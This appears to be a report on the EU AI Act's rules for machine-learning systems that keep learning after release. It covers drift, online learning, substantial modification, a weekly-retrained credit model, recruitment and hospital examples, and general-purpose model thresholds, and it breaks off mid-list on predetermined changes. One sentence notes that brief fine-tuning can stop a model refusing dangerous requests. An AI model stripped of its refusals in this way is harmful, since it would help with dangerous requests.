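# What the EU AI Act requires of machine-learning systems that keep learning: transparency, documentation and monitoring

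## Background: learning from changing data, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. Its rules for high-risk systems follow the pattern of European product-safety law, under which the maker checks a product against a list of requirements before release and then monitors it in use. That pattern suits products such as lifts and toys, which change little after they leave the factory. But some machine-learning systems are updated every week, or even every second, with newly arriving data, and the world that the data describes changes too. This makes it hard to know how far a check made before release still applies once the system has changed, and what its makers and users must record, disclose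 and monitor as it changes.

### Data streams and drift

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program fits to past examples. In a credit model, each example pairs what the lender knew about an applicant with whether that person later repaid. The textbook procedure is to collect a fixed set of examples, train the model on some of them, test it on the rest, and release it. In a data stream, data arrives continuously, so the set is never complete, and the system uses the data in order of arrival. Card payments, incoming email, loan applications and sensor readings from a water network all arrive as streams.

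The textbook procedure assumes that future data will closely resemble the training data. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 100 studies, reports that this assumption fails in nearly every real application. People change their behaviour, sensors degrade, and new kinds of case appear while old ones vanish. Such changes are collectively called drift.

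Drift has an exact definition. Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts, and let P(X,Y) be their joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Call the distribution at the time of training P_s and the distribution at some later time P_t. Drift has occurred if

P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_s(X,Y).

The joint distribution is a product of two factors, P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). P(X) describes which cases come in. P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is for a case of a given kind. A change in P(X) alone is data drift, and a change in P(Y|X) is concept drift. (Some writers stretch "concept drift" to cover any change in the joint distribution, which throws away a useful distinction.)

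Suppose, for example, that 20% of a lender's applicants carry heavy debts and default at a rate of 8%, while the other 80% default at 3%. The overall default rate is 4%. If the heavily indebted share grows to 35% and nothing else changes, the overall rate rises to 4.75%, but a model that had learned the 8% and 3% rates is still right about both groups. Now suppose instead that the indebted share stays at 20% and a rise in interest rates pushes that group's default rate from 8% to 12%. The overall rate rises to 4.8%, and the model now underestimates the risk for a fifth of applicants. A lender who watched only the overall default rate could not tell which of the two changes had happened.

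Data drift is sometimes harmful. A model that saw few heavily indebted applicants in training may predict their risk poorly, and it will then make more errors as their share of applicants grows. Drift can be abrupt, as when a government ends a wage subsidy overnight, or too gradual to notice from one week to the next.

### Four ways a system meets new data

A system's output can be written as f(x; θ, M), where x is the input, θ the learned parameters, and M any stored material the system looks up to produce the output. Systems differ in which of θ and M change after release.

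A frozen model's θ and M stay fixed, but its accuracy can still fall if the incoming cases change or the relationship between cases and outcomes changes.

Under scheduled retraining, the provider replaces the deployed model at intervals with one trained on newer data. θ changes only at each release, so someone could test each version before it goes live. This is the traditional way to keep up with drift, and each round requires manual work and computing time.

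Online learning does away with the gap between versions. The system updates θ automatically as new data arrives, while it is in use. In one common form, each new outcome y_t moves the parameters a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇ℓ(f(x_t; θ_t), y_t)

Here ℓ measures the error, ∇ℓ is its slope with respect to the parameters, and η sets the size of the step. A busy system may go through thousands of parameter settings in a day without an engineer looking at any of them. Cabrera Martin and colleagues say that one advantage of systems that adapt by themselves is that they need less human upkeep. They also describe the characteristic danger, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it takes in new data.

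Researchers usually evaluate online learners by a method called test-then-train. The system predicts each case before seeing the outcome, the evaluator scores the prediction, and the system then trains on the case. The running total of the losses, Σ ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t), is called the prequential error, where ŷ_t is the prediction for case t, y_t is the true outcome and ℓ is the loss function. No one has to set aside test data, because every case is used for both testing and training. But the evaluator can't score a prediction until the true outcome is known, so late outcomes delay the evaluation. The recipient of a spam message may report it within minutes, while a lender may wait a year to learn whether a loan will be repaid.

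The fourth pattern is a fixed model with stored memory or changing reference data. The parameters θ stay the same, but the stored data M changes. For example, a customer-service assistant built on a language model may look up the firm's current documents before it replies, and a face-recognition system may compare camera images with a watch-list that staff edit daily. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days, even though an inspector who compared only the parameters would find no change.

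### Providers, deployers and the risk tiers

All four patterns fit the Act's definition of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's consolidated text of the amended Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the definition covers frozen models as well as those that learn online.

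The Act places most of the duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company that builds a model for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

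What they have to do depends on the system's risk tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four:

- unacceptable risk, which the Act bans outright (nine practices, social scoring among them)
- high risk, where the heavy requirements apply
- limited risk, where the main duty is openness, for example telling people that they are talking to a machine
- minimal or no risk, for which the Act sets no specific requirements

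A system can be high-risk in either of two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product regulated by the European product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice.

Annex III lists several of the most common stream applications. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including software that filters applications and ranks candidates. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

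The 2026 amendments rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a European law's articles, a system meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience does not meet the first condition. A model meant only to reduce a water company's pumping costs therefore fails that condition, but it could still meet the second if a wrong output might burst a water main.

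Other data-stream applications are generally not high-risk. Point 5(b) excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and Annex III does not list spam filtering or the ordinary recommendation of films, songs or products. A recommender system is high-risk only if it has a listed use, such as targeting job advertisements (point 4(a)).

The AI Act's risk tiers depend on what a system is for, not on how much it changes after release. Oddly, fraud detection is exempt from the high-risk category, although it is a standard example of drift, since fraudsters change tactics precisely because the detector has learned the old ones. A credit model is high-risk even if nobody has updated it for three years.

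Article 6(3) provides the one general exemption for systems in the areas listed in Annex III. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring does this, so credit-scoring providers cannot use the exemption.

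### The check before release

Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that it meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Those requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, are involved only for biometric systems and for many of the regulated products in Annex I.

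After release, the provider must run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This is roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

The requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Harmonised standards are meant to fill that gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks one or more of the recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard. It then reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes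 a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

Once the standard is cited this way, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider without one has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means and be ready to defend its answer to an authority.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

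The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. On 8 July 2026, the Parliament and the Council adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July and postponed the Annex III date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I date by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

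The recitals give two main reasons. The standards and other guidance that providers were meant to rely on were late, and the national authorities meant to supervise them were also set up late. The legislators reasoned that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs by more than the benefit of keeping it.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original eight prohibitions |
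| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models and governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI-made sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; the marking duty for generative systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

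The delay covers only some of the rules for high-risk systems. The amended Article 113 postpones three sections of Chapter III: Section 1 (which systems are high-risk), Section 2 (the requirements) and Section 3 (the duties of providers, deployers and others). Within these sections, it exempts Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification. It does not postpone Section 5 of Chapter III, which contains the conformity assessment procedure, or Chapter IX, which contains post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Formally, those parts have applied since 2 August 2026.

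This probably changes little in practice, because the duties in Section 5 and Chapter IX that concern high-risk systems apply only once a system is classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification do not apply yet. A provider of an Annex III system can reasonably plan around 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same date for the Annex III high-risk rules.

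The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems released before the relevant date, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model that the maker sells while the design stays the same. This rule is easy to apply to a mass-produced machine but harder to apply to a model that its provider retrains every week, because someone first has to decide whether new parameters amount to a significant change in design. A provider who can argue that they do not has a reason to release before the deadline.

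### Where the standards stand

Most of the standards whose lateness caused much of the delay are still missing. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed both that deadline and the extended one of August 2025.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary step. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive result in the Enquiry (the open consultation stage) can now skip the final formal vote. Comments from the consultation go into the next version of the standard, and work on that version starts immediately after the first is published. This saves time, but providers who build a compliance process around a first edition can expect a second one fairly soon.

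CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month; the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, among others. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

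The one finished standard covers quality management systems, the internal policies and procedures by which a provider keeps itself compliant. It is among the least useful standards for a lender, because under Article 17(4) a financial institution that already follows EU rules on internal governance satisfies most of the duty to have such a system. The standards on how accurate a credit model must be, and on what its logs must contain after an update, are still drafts that nobody can rely on in law.

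### A credit-scoring model that changes every week

We can test each of these rules on a hypothetical lender. It built its own credit-scoring model, so it is both provider and deployer. If it had bought the model, the vendor would be the provider and the lender only the deployer. The lender first puts the system into service in 2028, after the Annex III date, so the concession for older systems does not apply. Point 5(b) makes the system high-risk, and the lender carries out the conformity assessment itself.

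Each week the lender replaces the model with one trained on newer data. This is scheduled retraining as defined above, though if the whole process ran automatically, with no one reviewing the new version before release, it would differ little from online learning.

The lender receives 2,000 applications a week and approves half. Twelve months after making a loan, it finds out whether the borrower has defaulted. It never learns whether the 1,000 applicants it turned down each week would have repaid.

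During the first year, the system's own decisions have no outcomes yet, so the first 52 or so updates use loans that the lender granted by its previous method. After that, each weekly update has 1,000 new outcomes, all from decisions made a year earlier. At any moment, about 52,000 loans are outstanding with unknown results. If the link between applicants' circumstances and default shifts in March, the first loans made under the new conditions yield their results the following March, after the lender has replaced the model about 52 times.

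At the conformity assessment, the model has an AUC of 0.78. AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. The curve plots the share of defaulters the model catches against the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 40 of 1,000 loans end in default, there are 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, and an AUC of 0.78 means that the model orders about 29,950 of them correctly.

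AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks applicants, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Doubling every applicant's estimated risk would leave the AUC unchanged. AUC can also improve while a model gets worse in other ways. In the earlier example of two groups of borrowers, a model that scores the indebted group at 8% and the other group at 3% has an AUC of about 0.60. When the indebted group's true default rate rises to 12%, the unchanged model's AUC rises to about 0.66, because more of the defaulters now come from the group it already scored as riskier. But the model now understates that group's risk by a third.

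The figure of 0.78 also comes entirely from applicants the lender approved, since only they have outcomes to rank. No one has measured how well the model ranks the other half of the applicants.

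## When an update makes a legally new system

By the end of 2029, the lender's credit model will have the same name, code and purpose as the one the lender assessed in 2028, but weekly retraining will have replaced its parameters dozens of times. Whether it is still legally the same system depends on whether it has undergone a "substantial modification", as defined in Article 3(23) of the AI Act. A high-risk system that has been substantially modified counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4).

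### What the definition covers

A substantial modification is a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats effects on compliance and changes of purpose as separate triggers.

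Whether the provider foresaw a change depends on what it wrote down. The same retraining can be routine for one provider and a substantial modification for a competitor that left it out of its assessment. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who will have to reassess what later on. (Article 43(4) also exempts learning that the provider declared in advance, under conditions of its own.)

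The compliance trigger is less clear. Read literally, it covers improvements too, since raising the credit model's AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 affects its accuracy, which is one of the requirements. The recital behind the rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. On that reading, almost any unforeseen retraining would qualify. A narrower reading would include only changes that put in doubt whether the system still meets a requirement. This reading is more workable, but nothing in the Act confirms it.

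Even on the narrower reading, an update that improves average performance may be a substantial modification. Suppose the lender's model wrongly flags 10% of good borrowers as risky. The rate is 14% among those under 30, who make up a fifth of good borrowers, and 9% among the rest. An update changes these two rates to 17% and 7%. The overall rate falls to 9%, but the gap between younger and older borrowers doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points. Schnurr proposes that regulators consider significant effects on bias, robustness and interpretability as well as on performance, and new functions that add or heighten risks. By those criteria, this update could be a substantial modification even though it made the model more accurate overall.

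It also matters which earlier version the provider compares the new one with. If each weekly update lowers the AUC by 0.001, no single update looks important. After 52 updates the AUC is 0.728, and the model correctly orders about 2,000 fewer of the 38,400 pairs of defaulters and good borrowers in the earlier example. The definition refers to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests comparing each version with the assessed one. But it also refers to "a change", in the singular, so a provider could argue that none of its 52 changes qualifies. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would add to the compliance burden. The extra burden would be small for a lender that already tests every version against the assessed one.

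The purpose trigger depends on the provider's own words, because Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions it specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Suppose the lender assessed its model for consumer loans of up to €20,000 and then starts using it to score mortgage applicants. Both uses fall under point 5(b) of Annex III, but the sums, the applicants and the consequences of a refusal differ. Schnurr thinks one can assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial. He finds an expansion within a single listed use, as in this example, more ambiguous and wants the Commission to set a threshold.

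### The Blue Guide's test for products

The concept comes from the law on physical products. The Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 notice on applying EU product rules, has a test with three criteria, which Schnurr sets out. A modified product counts as a new one if:

1. its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
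3. someone makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service

All three conditions must hold. Fitting a much faster motor to a lift probably meets the first two, but replacing the motor with one of the original type does not. The Blue Guide is not legally binding, but the EU's Machinery Regulation contains a similar definition that applies from January 2027.

The AI Act's version is wider in two respects. Under Article 3(23), a change counts if it affects compliance or alters the purpose, even if it does not increase the risk. Article 43(4) requires the new assessment whether or not anyone distributes the modified system further, so a lender that uses its model only in-house cannot rely on the third criterion to avoid the assessment.

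The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. This is of little help with a retrained model, because the provider still has to find out whether the update affects compliance. The Blue Guide also does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that a modification does not affect. If the same holds under the AI Act, a lender that redesigns the screen on which its staff review decisions would have to redo its work on human oversight but could keep its accuracy tests. A provider could reuse less after retraining, because new parameters can change any of the model's outputs.

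The lender carries out its own assessment, so it would not have to wait for an outside body. But if every weekly update were a substantial modification, the lender would have to complete 52 assessments a year, each before the new version goes live. Few lenders would then retrain weekly, and some would leave an ageing model in place.

### When someone else makes the change

The lender built its own system, so it is the provider whoever changes the model. For a firm that buys a system, a change can do more than trigger a new assessment. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

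- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk

The original vendor then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. They also allow fines for breaching this duty. A vendor does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. That exception suits the vendor of a general chatbot, but it seems not to apply to a vendor whose system was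 high-risk from the start.

A vendor may not find out that a third party has modified its system. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the third party to tell the original provider. It is also unclear how far a vendor must watch for modifications by its customers. The vendor could therefore keep sending updates to a system that now legally has a different provider.

### Four changes to a recruitment system

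Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys software for screening job applications. The vendor assessed the software for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. The retailer's HR department then also uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate all these changes. That view is convincing because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed. The retailer would then become the provider.

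He then describes variants in which much less changes, and leaves their classification open.

In one case, the retailer leaves the software unchanged but uses it for every job it advertises, including accounting jobs, which are outside the purpose the vendor assessed. A substantial modification under Article 3(23) requires a change to the AI system, and the retailer has changed only how it uses the system. On a strict reading, it is a deployer that has disregarded the instructions for use, which breaches Article 26 but does not make it a provider. Recital 128 supports the opposite view, because it treats a system as new when its intended purpose changes, without requiring a change to the system.

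Routine retraining is the variant closest to the credit model. The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and the model's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The purpose and kind of data stay the same, so retraining can be a substantial modification only if it affects compliance. Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for bias, so that requirement comes up again with a new training set even if overall accuracy holds up. If the vendor's assessment covered this kind of retraining by customers, it is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, the retailer has to judge whether the shift affects compliance, and it may not have the vendor's original test results for each group, which are the obvious evidence.

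Next, the HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's interface. The code and the training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. The vendor obviously foresaw that customers would change the weights, because it built a control for them, but it may not have foreseen this in the conformity assessment. If it tested only the default weights, the assessment contains no evidence about how the system performs when a customer gives length of experience five times its default weight. The sensible solution is for the vendor to assess a range of settings and make the interface block anything outside it.

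In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath its software with a newer version, which significantly affects predictive accuracy. The vendor is already the provider, so Article 25 is not relevant. According to Schnurr, whether the update makes a legally new system depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it or the exception for continued learning covers it. The exception seems not to fit, because replacing a model is not continued learning. The replacement is closer to recital 128's example of a changed software architecture. Unless the vendor planned for it in the initial assessment, it should expect to do a new assessment, even if the newer model is better.

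A provider may also want to try a new version on real users before switching to it. The lender could send 100 of its 2,000 weekly applicants to the new model and the rest to the old one. Schnurr points out that regulators could treat such a trial either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, subject to safeguards including a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. A lender that uses the new model to decide real applications would be unwise to rely on the research exemption.

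### The missing guidelines, and a model for them

Article 96(1)(c) requires the Commission to clarify cases like these by issuing guidelines on how to apply the rules on substantial modification in practice (European Commission, *Article 96*). The Commission planned to write them during 2026 (European Commission, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have come out, even in draft. The draft guidelines it released on 19 May deal with which systems are high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported a consultation on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments but no guidelines on modification.

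The nearest available legal model is the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act. It defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act, as a change after release that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which Schnurr summarises, applies that definition to software updates. The main test is whether an update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Factors to consider include whether the update opens new routes of attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The guidance also gives examples of updates that count as substantial modifications and updates that do not.

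Schnurr values the guidance more for its method than for its thresholds, since the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with security. Another reason for caution is that retraining usually has wider effects than a security patch. A typical patch fixes a vulnerability and changes nothing else, so its maker can say with some confidence that risk has gone down. In the under-30s example, by contrast, one update made the model better for four-fifths of good borrowers and worse for the rest. A test for new or increased risks would still work there, but only if the provider measured each group separately.

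Schnurr also recommends that the AI guidelines sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system (new tools or data sources, for example), its safeguards, or the organisation that runs it. Organisational changes can affect compliance even when the model stays the same. If the lender stops having an employee review rejections, for example, it may no longer meet the requirement for human oversight.

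He wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime, because a very broad definition would discourage providers from improving their systems. Some large technology companies would benefit from this, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared. The argument is still sound, because drifting models need updates and nobody benefits if the law makes them too expensive.

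### When the system stays the same and its surroundings change

Schnurr's second case is a hospital that runs four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. Before an operation, System A estimates the patient's risk of death or major complications. System B suggests anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with patients System A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with tight alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for the others, so that staff do not get too many alarms. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on System C's output.

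The vendor of System A now recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of System A. But the providers of Systems B and C validated their products with System A's old scores, and System C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

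A more accurate score can do harm. Suppose System C applies tight thresholds to patients whose risk is above 10%. The old System A put an 80-year-old patient's risk at 12%, and the new one puts it at 8%, which is closer to the truth. System C therefore now applies loose thresholds to her. If it had been catching complications in patients like her only because System A overstated their risk, staff will now hear about those complications later.

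For System C this is drift, since a score of 8% no longer means what it meant during validation. The Act's wording suggests that drift alone is not a "change to an AI system". In the function f(x; θ, M), retraining changes θ, which is plainly part of the system. Editing the stored data M arguably changes the system too, though a provider that designs a face-recognition system around a daily watch-list has surely foreseen the edits. But a change in the incoming cases x, or in how they relate to outcomes, happens outside the system.

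The Act deals with shifts in patients or interest rates through post-market monitoring and corrective action. If the definition covered every such shift, a system could become legally new overnight without anyone having done anything, and possibly without anyone knowing. Recital 128 gives some support to the broader reading, because it applies whenever "a change occurs" that may affect compliance, and its example of a new operating system concerns the software beneath the AI system. One could argue that a changed feed from System A is no more external to System C than a new operating system would be. But an AI system runs on its operating system, and someone decides to replace that operating system.

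The definition of substantial modification awkwardly puts the burden of proof on the more careful lender. A lender that retrains its model to repair decay has to show that it foresaw the retraining or that compliance is unaffected. Letting the model decay for three years would not count as a substantial modification, because the lender would have made no change to it.

Another approach is to treat the hospital's whole chain as one AI system, so that the update to System A becomes a change to the chain. Then someone has to be the chain's provider. The hospital connected the four systems and may be the only party that knows how they interact, but it never assessed them together, so there is no initial assessment to compare the change with. Schnurr says it is not obvious how to locate a substantial modification in such a chain or how to divide responsibility for it. Article 25(4) requires a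 written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. That helps if the vendor of System C bought System A as a component, but here the hospital joined them. The hospital should insist that each vendor give notice before changing a score that another system uses.

### Systems released before the rules apply

Article 111(2) sets a differently worded test for older systems, which lose their exemption only through "significant changes in their designs". If the lender had put its credit model into service in November 2027 instead of 2028 and retrained it every week, it would have replaced the model about 104 times by November 2029. The system would still be exempt unless this retraining counted as a significant change in its design.

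The case for exemption starts from the word "design". On this view, the lender designed a procedure that trains a certain type of model on certain data about applicants and produces a new version each week. Retraining carries out that design without altering it. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, fits this view because it puts the system's general logic, its key design choices and what it is designed to optimise under "design specifications", and describes the training data in a separate point. The phrase "type and model" in recital 39 of the 2026 amendments also suggests that lawmakers were thinking of a product line rather than its individual parameter values.

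However, a machine-learning system's behaviour comes mostly from what it has learned. Two versions with the same code can approve different people, and the unchanged training script makes no difference to an applicant who is refused. Recital 39 also allows further units to enter the market only "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", which is stricter than the article's test of significant change. If retraining never counts as a significant change, a private lender could use the exemption indefinitely, because the exemption has a final date only for systems meant for public authorities.

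Recital 177 of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. The ordinary definition of substantial modification is hard to apply to the older credit model, however, because it depends on an initial conformity assessment, which the model never had. If having no assessment means that the lender foresaw no changes, every retraining counts as unforeseen, and the exemption could end with the first update that affects accuracy or bias. The lender could not use the exception for declared learning either, because it had no assessment in which to declare anything. Taken literally, the equivalence would treat an older system more harshly than a new one that has been through the full procedure, which can hardly be the purpose of a transitional concession.

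The more persuasive reading is probably that retraining does not change the design if the inputs, type of model and objective stay the same, but may do so if any of them changes. If the lender starts using applicants' bank transactions, or replaces a simple statistical formula with a neural network, it should expect to lose the exemption. The provision is untested, so if the lender relies on the exemption, it should record what stayed constant across its 104 versions, because it may have to prove that the design did not change.

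### General-purpose models, which have no assessed baseline

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. Chapter V of the Act places duties on the model's provider but does not require a conformity assessment. An updated model therefore cannot be compared with an initial assessment, and Article 3(23) cannot be applied to it as it is to a credit model.

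Whether a system built on such a model counts as legally new usually depends on its purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that filters job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even if it has not altered the underlying model. He finds it less clear what happens when a company gives all its staff the same chat system as a general assistant and some people in HR begin to use it to compare candidates. The company may then be using a recruitment system without anyone having decided to deploy one.

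If a provider's update lets an assistant plan and use other software, an assistant that previously summarised documents might start ranking candidates as one step in a larger task. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) badly suited to such cases because it presupposes that someone changed the system's purpose.

A separate test applies to general-purpose models. Someone who modifies one becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most capable models). The test comes from guidelines that the Commission published on 18 July 2025 (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The guidelines are not binding, but according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for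 general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, they are a good indication of how regulators will apply the Act.

Because that is hard to judge, the guidelines add an indicative threshold based on computation. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

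Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller, specialised data set, falls far short of this threshold. A recruitment vendor that uses 10²⁰ FLOP to adapt the model in the example reaches one ten-thousandth of it. Even if the vendor did this every week and regulators added up the totals, it would take about 190 years to reach the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply, but computation is a rough guide to how much a model has changed. A short round of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and that change may matter more than teaching it Finnish in a long round.

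A vendor whose modification falls below the threshold may have no duties as a model provider, but it is still subject to the high-risk rules and may have all the duties of a provider of a recruitment system. A company whose modification crosses the threshold may avoid the model provider's duties if it uses the modified model only internally. Schnurr explains that recital 97 sets three conditions for this exception: the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others, it does not affect people's rights, and the model carries no systemic risk. A lender that scored applicants with such a model would fail the second condition, and almost certainly the first.

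The guidelines treat the original provider's further development of a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update does not normally create a new model. Article 53 still requires the provider to keep technical documentation up to date, covering the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and to give up-to-date information to companies that build the model into their own systems. Many open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties. Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

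These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

A recruitment vendor needs this information before it switches to a new underlying model, so that it can judge whether the change affects its own system's compliance. Article 53 sets no notice period, so the vendor would benefit from negotiating one in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, along with the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

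## Learning that the provider declares in advance

A lender that retrains its credit model every week can avoid 52 new conformity assessments a year if it plans the retraining properly at the start. The second part of Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that keep learning. Going by the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page and by recital 128, a change is not a substantial modification if four conditions hold:

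1. the high-risk system continues to learn after its release
2. the provider pre-determined the change, including its effect on performance, at the initial conformity assessment
3. that assessment covered the change
4. the technical documentation describes the change under point 2(f) of Annex IV

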